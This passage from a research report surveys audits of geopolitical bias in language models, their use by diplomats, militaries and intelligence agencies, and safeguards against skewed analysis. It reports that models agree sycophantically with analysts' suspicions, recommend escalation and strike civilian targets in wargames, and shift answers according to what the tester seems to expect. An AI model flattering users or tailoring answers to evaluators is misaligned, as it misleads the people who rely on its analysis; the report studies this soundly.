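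Until someone runs such tests, Russia's record is enough to explain why three models named it most often. Mistral's answers look most like a stereotype because they are nearly uniform.

### Writing in English and Chinese

People more often ask a chatbot to write something than to guess who vetoed a resolution. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts about 60 political issues. Thirty issues concerned China and came from American news, and thirty concerned the United States and came from Chinese news. With 100 templates, three wordings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts, after Lim and Röttger had compared it with human annotators on 500 of them.

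About half to two-thirds of the texts were neutral. The table gives the percentages that were mostly or entirely favourable, followed by those that were mostly or entirely critical.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 / 33 | 31 / 18 | 22 / 11 | 27 / 8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 / 40 | 22 / 33 | 21 / 18 | 24 / 16 |
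| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 / 34 | 38 / 15 | 14 / 19 | 17 / 30 |
| Qwen3 | 13 / 27 | 39 / 11 | 13 / 19 | 14 / 30 |

When prompted in English, even the two Chinese models wrote more critical than favourable texts about China, and DeepSeek was as critical as GPT-4o-mini. Prompting in Chinese reliably improved the descriptions of China, and every model except Llama then wrote more favourable than critical texts. On American issues, Chinese prompts made the Chinese models more critical and the American models slightly more favourable. This difference agrees with Waight and colleagues' audit, in which Chinese prompts had no consistent effect on how models described the United States.

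The table can't show whether a model prefers one country to the other, because the issues differ. American news supplied subjects such as fentanyl and the treatment of Uyghurs, and Chinese news supplied gun violence and Boeing's safety failures. Comparisons between languages, or between models on the same issues, are safer.

Lim and Röttger also measured how far the grades diverged, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese makers. Language mattered more than the maker for many issues about China, but less for several about the United States, such as its influence in Latin America. They suggest differences in training text as one explanation, but they had no access to that text and treat their findings on makers as purely descriptive.

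### Disputed history and ratings of leaders

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour their makers' countries, for example whether a Russian model sides with Moscow. They used 109 disputed historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two statements, one from the point of view of each country in the dispute. The model could choose either statement, call both equally correct or call both wrong.

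GigaChat, a model from the Russian company Sber, chose the American view of events between the United States and the Soviet Union 64 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers works for Sber's AI division, and the result is unlikely to improve the company's image in Russia.

On events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 81 percent of cases and GigaChat in 71 percent. Qwen 2.5 72B chose the American view in 31 percent and the Chinese view in 21 percent, and most often called the two equally correct. Llama 4 Maverick's answers were similar to Qwen's. These percentages come from only 14 events, each tested three times, so a single event can move a result by seven points. The test also had no answer key, and one side's account of an event may be more accurate, so a preference for the American view isn't necessarily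 bias.

Asking for an unbiased answer had little effect. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view went from 81 to 83 percent. Telling the models which country held which view affected some of them much more. GigaChat's share of American choices fell from 71 to 14 percent as it switched to calling the views equally correct. Swapping the labels, so that the American argument carried China's name and the Chinese argument America's, led three models to most often call both views wrong. This was presumably because the arguments didn't fit the countries, which suggests that the models' answers depended on the content as well as the names.

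Salnikov and colleagues then told each model that it was a Chinese patriot. Every model, including the Russian one, chose the Chinese view at least 93 percent of the time. The models could evidently produce either country's account, which fits the suggestion that models learn several national accounts and that later training or the prompt selects one. This is weak evidence, however, because the models were obeying an explicit instruction.

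For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate countries and leaders in March 2025 from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). All four gave their lowest country ratings to Russia and China. DeepSeek rated both higher than the Western models did, but it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan. It rated Xi Jinping slightly below neutral on human rights and above neutral on domestic policy, and it consistently preferred Emmanuel Macron. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron any higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated China and Xi higher when prompted in Chinese.

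Of the models in these audits, Grok provides the closest test of forum text's influence, because its training data includes many posts from the social network X. Its ratings were the lowest overall, with low scores for nearly every leader, but it rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although X's owner, Elon Musk, had criticised him. If the posts were responsible, they seem to have made the model harsher in general rather than towards China in particular. This is weak evidence of the posts' effect, because Grok differs from the other models in many ways besides its data.

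Chang and colleagues also instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a given opinion of a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements about that leader, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The assigned opinion had less effect on their agreement with unflattering falsehoods, especially in GPT-4o. A model that favoured a country might similarly accept inflated claims about its technology, but nobody has tested this, and the opinions in this study came from the prompt rather than from pretraining.

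### Do Chinese models repeat Beijing's positions?

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, asked 25 recent models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages. Ozerov graded free-form answers on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 is the most pro-China. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing openly. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Ozerov's list of models, which appears to run from most to least pro-China, starts with DeepSeek R1 and ends with Grok 4.7, but Chinese and American models are mixed in the middle. For example, the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro comes after Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

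Results from other tests of Chinese models sound much worse. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time in English and 66.67 percent in Mandarin. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, and Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots strictly followed Beijing's line when questioned in simplified Chinese.

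These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differ. A model could repeat Beijing's version of a dispute over a reef in the South China Sea and still acknowledge human rights violations when asked directly in English. NewsGuard used only falsehoods that favour Beijing, so its test could detect a slant in only one direction, and it counted evasive answers as failures. Its comparison with Western models is also uneven, because it tested ten of them, almost all of which did well, on only two of the ten claims.

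Results also depend on the grading criteria. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with state authority on a question of values. Agreeing with a true official statement therefore also raises the score. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a US government memo in which officials similarly scored Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 partly by how closely their answers matched Beijing's talking points. These scores measure agreement with a government, but a study of stereotypes would also need to measure the accuracy of the answers.

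Ozerov found that models' answers also depended on how the test was set up. Requiring a yes or no answer changed some results substantially and led models to reason about what answer the tester expected. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when told that an American company was using them or when run inside software for coding agents. Prompts written in Chinese made most models more favourable to China, and the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones.

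A model can give similar answers in different languages and still favor China. *Model Audit*, a web page that accompanies Waight and colleagues' study, describes one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026. Its answers in English and Chinese are fairly similar because the English ones already praise China's "whole-process people's democracy". The model's odds of giving the more pro-China answer are about 40 times those of the average model. When Lim and Röttger tested an earlier DeepSeek model in English, it was as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini. But GLM-5.3 Flash, also recent, answered the question about human rights bluntly, so newer Chinese models haven't all moved in the same direction.

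The maker's country is an unreliable guide for another reason. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) tested only one model from most companies in its sample, and warned that this makes the effect of a model's origin hard to separate from the effects of its size, family and training. Most audits have this problem. Three of the audits above (Choi et al., Lim et al. and Salnikov et al.) also use GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to represent American AI. Its extreme results in two of them may be weak evidence about current American models.

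### The missing audit of AI programs

None of these audits covers what Beijing or Washington intends to do with AI, how carefully their companies test it, whether they steal it or how their armed forces use it. The closest evidence comes from a few technology issues among the 60 that Lim and Röttger studied. The table compares these with two issues on which the makers' models differ most, using the same divergence measure as before.

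| Issue | Difference between makers | Difference between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| Chinese cyber-espionage | 0.162 | 0.141 |
| US semiconductor export controls on China | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| US–China competition in the cyber domain | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| China's push for tech self-reliance | 0.010 | 0.211 |
| US–China space competition | 0.007 | 0.013 |

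American and Chinese models differed about ten times as much over Tibet and the Uyghurs as over chip export controls. On technological self-reliance, results varied widely with the language but hardly at all with who made the model. Bladon and Bent found a similar contrast in Qwen, whose preference for China was strongest on sovereignty and weakest on technology export controls. How a model writes about Tibet is therefore a poor guide to how it writes about chips.

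Questions about the theft of AI models may resemble those about cyber-espionage, where models from different makers differ more. The Chinese models refused 14 percent of the cyber-espionage prompts, compared with 2 percent for the American ones. Questions about an AI race may resemble those about space, on which all the models gave similar responses. Similar responses don't show that the models are balanced, because the divergence between American and Chinese models would also be close to zero if they had all absorbed the race narrative.

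Evidence from outside politics doesn't help much with the prediction. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that the model's slant extended to cultural and lifestyle subjects. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 2,000 questions about commerce and culture and found DeepSeek more balanced between countries than Gemini and GPT, which clearly favoured American brands and other American entities. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used questionnaires about morals and values and concluded that U.S. values persist in Chinese models. A Chinese model may defend Beijing on Taiwan, yet recommend products from different countries fairly evenly and express fairly American values.

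AI may also be a special case. China's content rules concentrate on national unity and the authority of the state, so companies have less reason to train their models on approved answers about topics such as how Chinese laboratories test for dangerous capabilities. A scale from anti-China to pro-China is also a poor fit for claims about AI, because the same claim can be favourable or unfavourable. The claim that China is about to overtake America in AI could appear in a proud Chinese newspaper or on an alarmed American forum, and the claim that China is years behind could be meant as an insult or a reassurance.

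A useful audit would need to judge models' answers about AI against the evidence. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. A model can report this without being hostile to China, but it treats the two countries unequally if it omits comparable American efforts when asked the same question about the Pentagon. A model could also fairly say that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety evaluations than American ones, but not that they don't care about safety.

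Questions about model theft raise the same problem as the veto test. If someone steals an American company's model and a user asks which country was probably responsible, China may be a sensible first guess. But a language model that named China whatever the circumstances would be as uninformative as one that blamed Russia for every veto.

### Old knowledge or hostility?

A model that still puts Chinese AI "two or three years" behind may only be repeating an outdated estimate that was once reasonable. GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023 and Llama 3.3's in December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 surprised many observers. Both models learned from text written when China did look far behind. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, notes that after ChatGPT came out in 2022, commentators in China itself asked why breakthroughs weren't happening there.

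This kind of error is much less likely on the subjects the audits cover. The disputes over Tibet and the Opium War haven't changed much since 2023, so an old cutoff can't easily explain a slant in answers about them. A model's answers about AI could be both outdated and hostile, and auditors would have to separate the two.

Asking a model about the best American and Chinese systems could help distinguish outdated knowledge from hostility. A model with outdated knowledge would name systems from 2023 for both countries. If it described current American systems correctly and got only the Chinese ones wrong, an old cutoff would be a poor explanation. Hostility could explain the errors, but so could the larger amount of English training text about American products.

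The direction of a model's errors about China also doesn't show whether it tends to describe the country badly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated China's progress. A model could learn such overestimates from its training text and repeat them without having that tendency.

Questions about motives are a cleaner test, because researchers can supply all the relevant facts. For example, they could describe a government buying 100,000 AI chips for a national research centre and change only the country's name. If a model called the purchase an investment when the buyer was the United States and a bid for dominance when it was China, a lack of recent news wouldn't explain the difference. The two governments' past conduct might, so researchers could add it to the prompt and see whether the difference remains.

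## What can go wrong when such models are used in policy analysis?

A skewed answer about China does damage mainly when someone acts on it. By late 2026, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers in several countries were using language models for research and drafting, and some agencies had begun to use them for parts of the analysis itself. There seems to be no public case in which a model's stereotype about a rival's AI program changed a government's decision. The evidence for the risk comes from reports on how governments use models and from experiments on how models answer.

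### How governments use language models

StateChat, the US State Department's chatbot, had more than 62,000 users in June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Staff use it at 98 percent of American diplomatic posts. Much of their work is reading reports and writing cables, the formal messages embassies use to report to Washington. The department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, and StateChat users report saving about two hours a week.

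Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users by September. The platform offered only Google's Gemini when it opened in December 2025, and the Pentagon has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Most military work is routine and unclassified, such as personnel files, logistics and contracts, so the number of users is weak evidence of how many people ask these models to assess China.

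The CIA's plans come closer to that kind of analysis. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence report) and check drafts against the agency's standards. He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The CIA had already used AI to generate an intelligence report, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as written without human involvement. Ellis also said that the agency had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, which covers how China and other adversaries use AI, so rival AI programs are among the subjects these tools will help with.

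Agencies are under pressure to move quickly. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered them to buy AI faster, and the National Security Agency is setting up an AI centre (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

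Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats* reports that the French foreign ministry gave a language tool to 13,000 diplomats and planned to add automatic summaries. Data labs at Germany's foreign ministry work on analysing documents for negotiations. Published figures on think tanks' use of such tools are harder to find.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has similar ambitions. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined the PLA's patents, purchases and research papers. It found that the PLA had designed tools to write intelligence reports, answer questions and give early warning, and had very likely built some of them on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. A congressional report from November, described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026),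 cites a request for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system. Such records show what the military wanted to buy, which may differ from what its analysts use.

### Advice on 400 foreign policy problems

The largest test of models as foreign policy advisers is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI to the American military. They had specialists write 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country declares a border treaty void and considers occupying the disputed area. The researchers created 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the roles. They then asked seven models to choose what one of the countries should do.

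When the choice was between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model advised China, Russia or India to use force that often. Models also tended to advise China and Russia to intervene less in other countries' affairs. But they advised China, Russia and India somewhat more often to reject or break agreements, though they recommended cooperation to all five countries in more than 75 percent of cases.

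Some scenarios suited only certain countries, which could have produced these differences, so Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared. The results were mostly the same. They tested the models only in English, and the figures date from December 2024, so they describe systems that are now old. Because the benchmark has no correct answers, it can show that models give different countries different advice but not which advice is bad.

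### Advising a country is different from predicting it

The models recommended force less often to China than to the United States, but they may still see China as aggressive. They were asked what China should do, while a stereotype about China is a belief about what it will do. A doctor can likewise advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting the patient to continue.

A model could advise China to hold back for several reasons. It might regard China as a cautious power and recommend what fits its habits, or regard China as dangerous and recommend restraint for that reason. It might expect China to lose a war that the United States would win, or its post-training might have made it reluctant to help a government with a bad reputation use force. Because friendly and hostile beliefs can lead to the same advice, CFPD results neither confirm nor refute that a model holds a hostile stereotype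 of China.

The simulated Security Council votes in the audit by Choi and colleagues came closer to testing predictions, and GPT-4o-mini portrayed China as far too obstructive in them. In CFPD, the larger GPT-4o was among the models least likely to recommend escalation. These results are compatible because a model can predict that a government will be obstructive and still advise it to show restraint.

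To separate a model's advice from its predictions, researchers could ask about each CFPD scenario twice, once for advice to China and once for the probability that China would use force, and then do the same for the United States. If the model gave both countries the same advice but rated China much more likely to use force, analysts would have to check that difference against the two countries' records.

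### From wargames to nuclear crises

Researchers first studied these risks in wargames, in which models control countries over several turns. In games between invented countries, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons in rare cases. Because the countries were invented, the models didn't need a stereotype about China to start an arms race. They may have learned from general writing about international politics to expect one. In a game between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models lead opposing states through nuclear crises. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

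*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. The models differed widely, with Llama averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Their tolerance for civilian deaths also rose from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that a single question would miss. These results concern targeting in war and are only weak evidence of how a model would judge another country's AI plans.

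The newest test, a successor to CFPD, is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, asking every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons an average of 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. China's rate was just below Britain's, and France's was level with Russia's, so the models didn't consistently recommend more restraint to Western countries than to Eastern ones.

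The United States ranked near the top for the use of force in CFPD but at the bottom for nuclear options in this study. A country with strong conventional forces has less need for nuclear threats, which may explain the difference. Some models also reasoned from official policy. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China referred to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences between countries bias, because some may fit the countries' real situations.

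The models often changed their answers when asked the same question under the same conditions, which is more worrying for an analyst. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, with the share ranging from 13 percent for Gemini to 42 percent for DeepSeek. An analyst who asks once and copies the answer into a briefing may be passing on a recommendation that the model produced by chance.

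### The same policy from Washington or Beijing

In the experiment closest to everyday policy work, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked four models to rate two international policies from 0 to 100, a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyber incidents. Each policy's description stayed the same except for the last sentence, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as its supporter.

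The first number in each cell is the average when the model gave only a score. The second is the average when it also had to give a short justification.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
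| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

Three models rated a policy much lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek's ratings hardly varied by supporter unless it had to explain them, in which case it also rated policies backed by China or Russia much lower. Claude's ratings under American and Chinese support differed by 8 points for the customs platform and about 27 for the cyber platform. The cyber platform is more relevant because an agreement on AI might well require governments to exchange reports of dangerous incidents.

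Some of this caution is reasonable. A government that shares security alerts with China has to consider what China might do with them, and a backer's reliability affects whether a policy will work. But the score combines an opinion of the policy with an opinion of its supporter, and an analyst can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed. Each average comes from only 20 answers, and both policies were mild and technical, so the gap could be quite different in size for an agreement on AI.

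### How a skewed answer could reach a decision

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In the justifications that Chupilkin collected, models described the same platform as credible and well coordinated when the European Union backed it, but brought up surveillance and hidden motives when China or Russia did. A model could likewise focus mainly on risks when summarising a Chinese proposal on AI safety and on benefits when summarising an American one. A minister who read only the two summaries would have no way to notice the slant. This is an inference from the language of the justifications, since Chupilkin asked for ratings rather than summaries.

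Language models can also hide the source of speculation. Waight and colleagues warn that a language model "severs information and opinion from their source" (reported in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). They were writing about state media, but the same can happen to forum posts. An analyst who reads in an anonymous comment that Beijing has a secret AGI program will probably discount the claim. If a chatbot states the same claim in the tone of a reference work, the analyst no longer sees the reason to discount it. An expert interviewed by The Foreign Service Journal (2026) expects that this authoritative tone may lead diplomats to believe their information is more complete and accurate than it is.

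Analysts who use the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose that each of *N* analysts estimates the chance that China will break an agreement. Each has a personal error that is independent of the others' and typically has size *s*, and all of them also take over a shared error *b* from the model. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/N

If 25 analysts have typical personal errors of 15 percentage points and no shared error, their average will typically be off by 3 points. If they all use a model that adds 15 points to each estimate, the average will be off by about 15 points, and adding more analysts won't fix it. Their agreement could also make the estimate look well supported. Until the summer of 2026, Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil, so users could not check its answers against another model on the platform.

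Errors may also pass from one rival's models to the other's. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A Chinese system trained this way could inherit an American model's mistaken beliefs about China or America, though it is unknown whether this has happened.

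A model can also repeat an analyst's own suspicion as if it were a finding, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy. An obvious case is a question that assumes there is a race to AGI. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported that the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned in June 2026 that sycophancy could distort intelligence assessments and make miscalculation more likely.

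Finally, what a model writes can become training text for the next one. Cables and secret assessments are not on the public web, so this would most likely happen through think tank reports, news articles and reference pages. LLMpedia's *Federal Ministry of Foreign Affairs (Germany)*, for example, is an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote entirely from what it had learned in training. The page says so at the top, but other sites could copy the text without the notice. If a forum's guess about Beijing entered such an article, a later model would be trained on it in a more respectable form, perhaps many times. Nobody appears to have traced a claim about a rival's AI program through this whole process, so it remains the most speculative of these routes.

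### A joint limit on AI

A small error in a probability can reverse a recommendation. Suppose that two governments have agreed to limit the computing power they use to train AI, and one of them is considering whether to stay in the agreement. All the numbers here are invented. Keeping the limit is worth +10 if the rival also keeps it and −20 if the rival secretly breaks it. Leaving is worth 0 either way. If *p* is the chance that the rival defects, the expected value of keeping the limit is

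10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

The expected value of staying is above zero only if *p*, the chance that the rival breaks its word, is below one third. An expert who puts *p* at 30 percent gets a value of +1 and recommends staying. A model's estimate of 45 percent gives −3.5, which favours leaving. The 15-point difference reverses the advice, even though both estimates imply that the rival will probably keep its word.

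The same error would not matter in every case. The table shows the results at other probabilities, and if inspections catch cheating early enough to halve the loss.

| Chance that the rival defects | Value of keeping the limit | Value if inspections halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +8.5 | +9 |
| 20% | +4 | +6 |
| 30% (expert) | +1 | +4 |
| 45% (model) | −3.5 | +1 |

With inspections, the limit is worth keeping as long as the chance of defection is below one half. An increase from 5 to 20 percent therefore doesn't change the advice, and the expert and the model would recommend the same thing. Better verification makes a decision less sensitive to forecasting errors, whether an expert or a model makes them.

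Near the threshold, a wrong decision loses little expected value in this calculation. If the expert is right, leaving gives up only 1. But the calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. The rival would see the government leave, and might take that as proof that the government had been racing all along. If analysts on both sides relied on models that overestimated the other side's chance of defecting, both governments could abandon a limit that both would have kept.

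Too much trust is also dangerous. If the true chance is 45 percent and a model estimates 30, the government stays in an agreement it should expect to lose from. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer models that rate the rival favorably. The experiments also don't show that real models err by 15 points on such a question. Chupilkin's gaps are about that size or larger, but they are differences in approval and can't be read as probabilities.

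### Human analysts are biased too

A defender of these tools could object that comparing them with experts is too flattering to the experts. In February 2026, the CIA withdrew or substantially revised 19 of its intelligence reports because they fell short of its standards and had not been independent of politics (CIA, 2026). An advisory board appointed by the president had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. Critics could suspect politics in that review as well, which strengthens the point that human analysis is hard to keep neutral.

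A model is also easier to examine than a human analyst. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times and change only the country's name, as Chupilkin did, whereas an analyst would soon notice and adjust. According to Haver, some Chinese military researchers expect generative AI to suggest scenarios that analysts have overlooked and to check their conclusions for bias. Haver warns that the opposite could happen if the PLA's analysts use models built to conform with Communist Party ideology.

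Models should be compared with real analysts, as the objection says, but an audit only helps if someone runs it on the system that analysts actually use. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok may have different instructions and documents from the public ones, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such setup separately. Human errors also vary more from person to person. Two analysts with opposite prejudices may correct each other in a meeting, but this is less likely if both started from the same model's draft.

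### Which safeguards work?

Telling a model to be neutral is the easiest safeguard, but a weak one. Such an instruction barely changed GPT-4o-mini's choices in the study by Salnikov and colleagues. In Bladon and Bent's study, it roughly halved Qwen's preference for China. Chupilkin's prompts told the models that they were not expressing a personal political opinion, but three of the four still rated policies lower when they had Chinese or Russian support.

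Chupilkin used the models' justifications to identify which risks they associated with each country. But asking for reasons also changed the scores, raising Gemini's rating of China-backed policies by 19 points and lowering DeepSeek's by 23. An explanation may also fail to reveal what caused the answer. A careful user would ask for the score with and without reasons and treat a large difference as a sign that neither score is stable.

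Retrieval addresses outdated knowledge by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages along with the question. GenAI.mil can do this with files that users supply, and it can also search the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). A study by the EU's crisis management laboratory, summarised by the disaster-prevention body DKKV, found that retrieval from trusted sources can make crisis analyses faster and better, though reliability remained a challenge. For a question about Chinese AI, the collection could include Beijing's five-year plan, procurement records and recent test results.

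Primary sources help less with interpretation. In Chupilkin's experiment, the prompt contained everything the model needed to know about the policy, but the supporter's name still changed the score. A model could likewise read China's AI+ plan in full and still describe its industrial aims as a cover for something else. Searching the open web may even bring in more forum speculation. An analyst should therefore choose the documents, or at least be able to see which ones the system used.

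Asking several models helps only if their errors differ. All four models that Choi and colleagues tested, including Alibaba's, in most areas rated China as less cooperative than its votes suggested, and averaging their answers would have preserved that error. DeepSeek seemed independent in Chupilkin's first test, but its answers agreed with those of the American models once it was required to give reasons. The CIA wants to buy from several companies, mainly so that no single company can restrict how the agency uses AI. This may also bring some variety, but the agency would have to measure how much.

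Prompting in several languages can reveal a slant that several models share. Lim and Röttger found that models described China more favourably when prompted in Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If an analyst asks about Beijing's plans in English and Chinese and gets different answers, at least one answer depends on the language. The disagreement is a reason to check the source documents instead of averaging the answers, since propaganda in one language doesn't necessarily cancel speculation in the other.

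The most direct remedy for speculation that has lost its source is to show where each claim came from. Each claim in a briefing would link to its source document, and the system would mark any claim without a link as the model's own inference. A reader could then see that "Beijing has expanded its chip purchases" comes from a customs record, while "Beijing is preparing to break out of the agreement" has no source document. There is still little evidence that this improves decisions. Models themselves make imperfect use of source labels, as the tests with conflicting tables in *Whose Facts Win?* showed. Someone also has to check that the linked passages support the claims.

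Analysts can easily use Chupilkin's method to check a model's judgements about another government. They would remove the country's name from a proposal, have the model assess it several times, then restore the name and repeat. If the score falls from 80 to 65 when "Country A" becomes China, the 15-point drop reflects the model's view of China, and the analyst can ask what evidence supports it. Details such as place names can still reveal the country, and the lower score may be justified, but the method lets a person review that judgement before it affects the recommendation.

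## How well do models and experts forecast rival AI programs?

In the example of a joint limit on AI, the expert's estimate of 30 percent was correct and the model's 45 percent was wrong, but in practice the reverse could be true. Nobody seems to have published accuracy scores for either experts or models on questions about rival AI programs alone. Forecasting tournaments do compare the two more generally. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and both had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance.

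### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments. Each question has a yes-or-no answer that nobody knows yet, so a model can't have learned it in training. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which require judgement about one-off events more often than dataset questions do.

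Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so a plain Brier score would favour those who happened to get easy ones. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score treats each squared error as a sum:

squared error = forecaster's effect + question's difficulty + chance

A statistical model estimates the first two from all the forecasts. The main leaderboard uses a simpler rule for market questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code. It sets a question's difficulty to the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave an event an 80 percent chance and it happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A model that forecast 90 percent has a squared error of 0.01, so its adjusted score is 0.01 minus 0.04, or −0.03, while a model that copied the market gets 0. The software then adds a constant to return the scores to a familiar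 scale.

Since March 2026 the institute has mainly published a "Brier Index", on which 50 percent is an uninformed guess and 100 percent is perfect, as Epoch AI explains. The published figures fit the formula

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

so a Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80 percent.

The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which the institute published in October 2025, gives their score as 0.081 and the best model's, GPT-4.5's, as 0.101 (lower is better). According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus and others, extending the trend had the models catching up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 percent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t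 Measure (Yet)* converts these figures to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the best AI system's error was about 50 percent higher.

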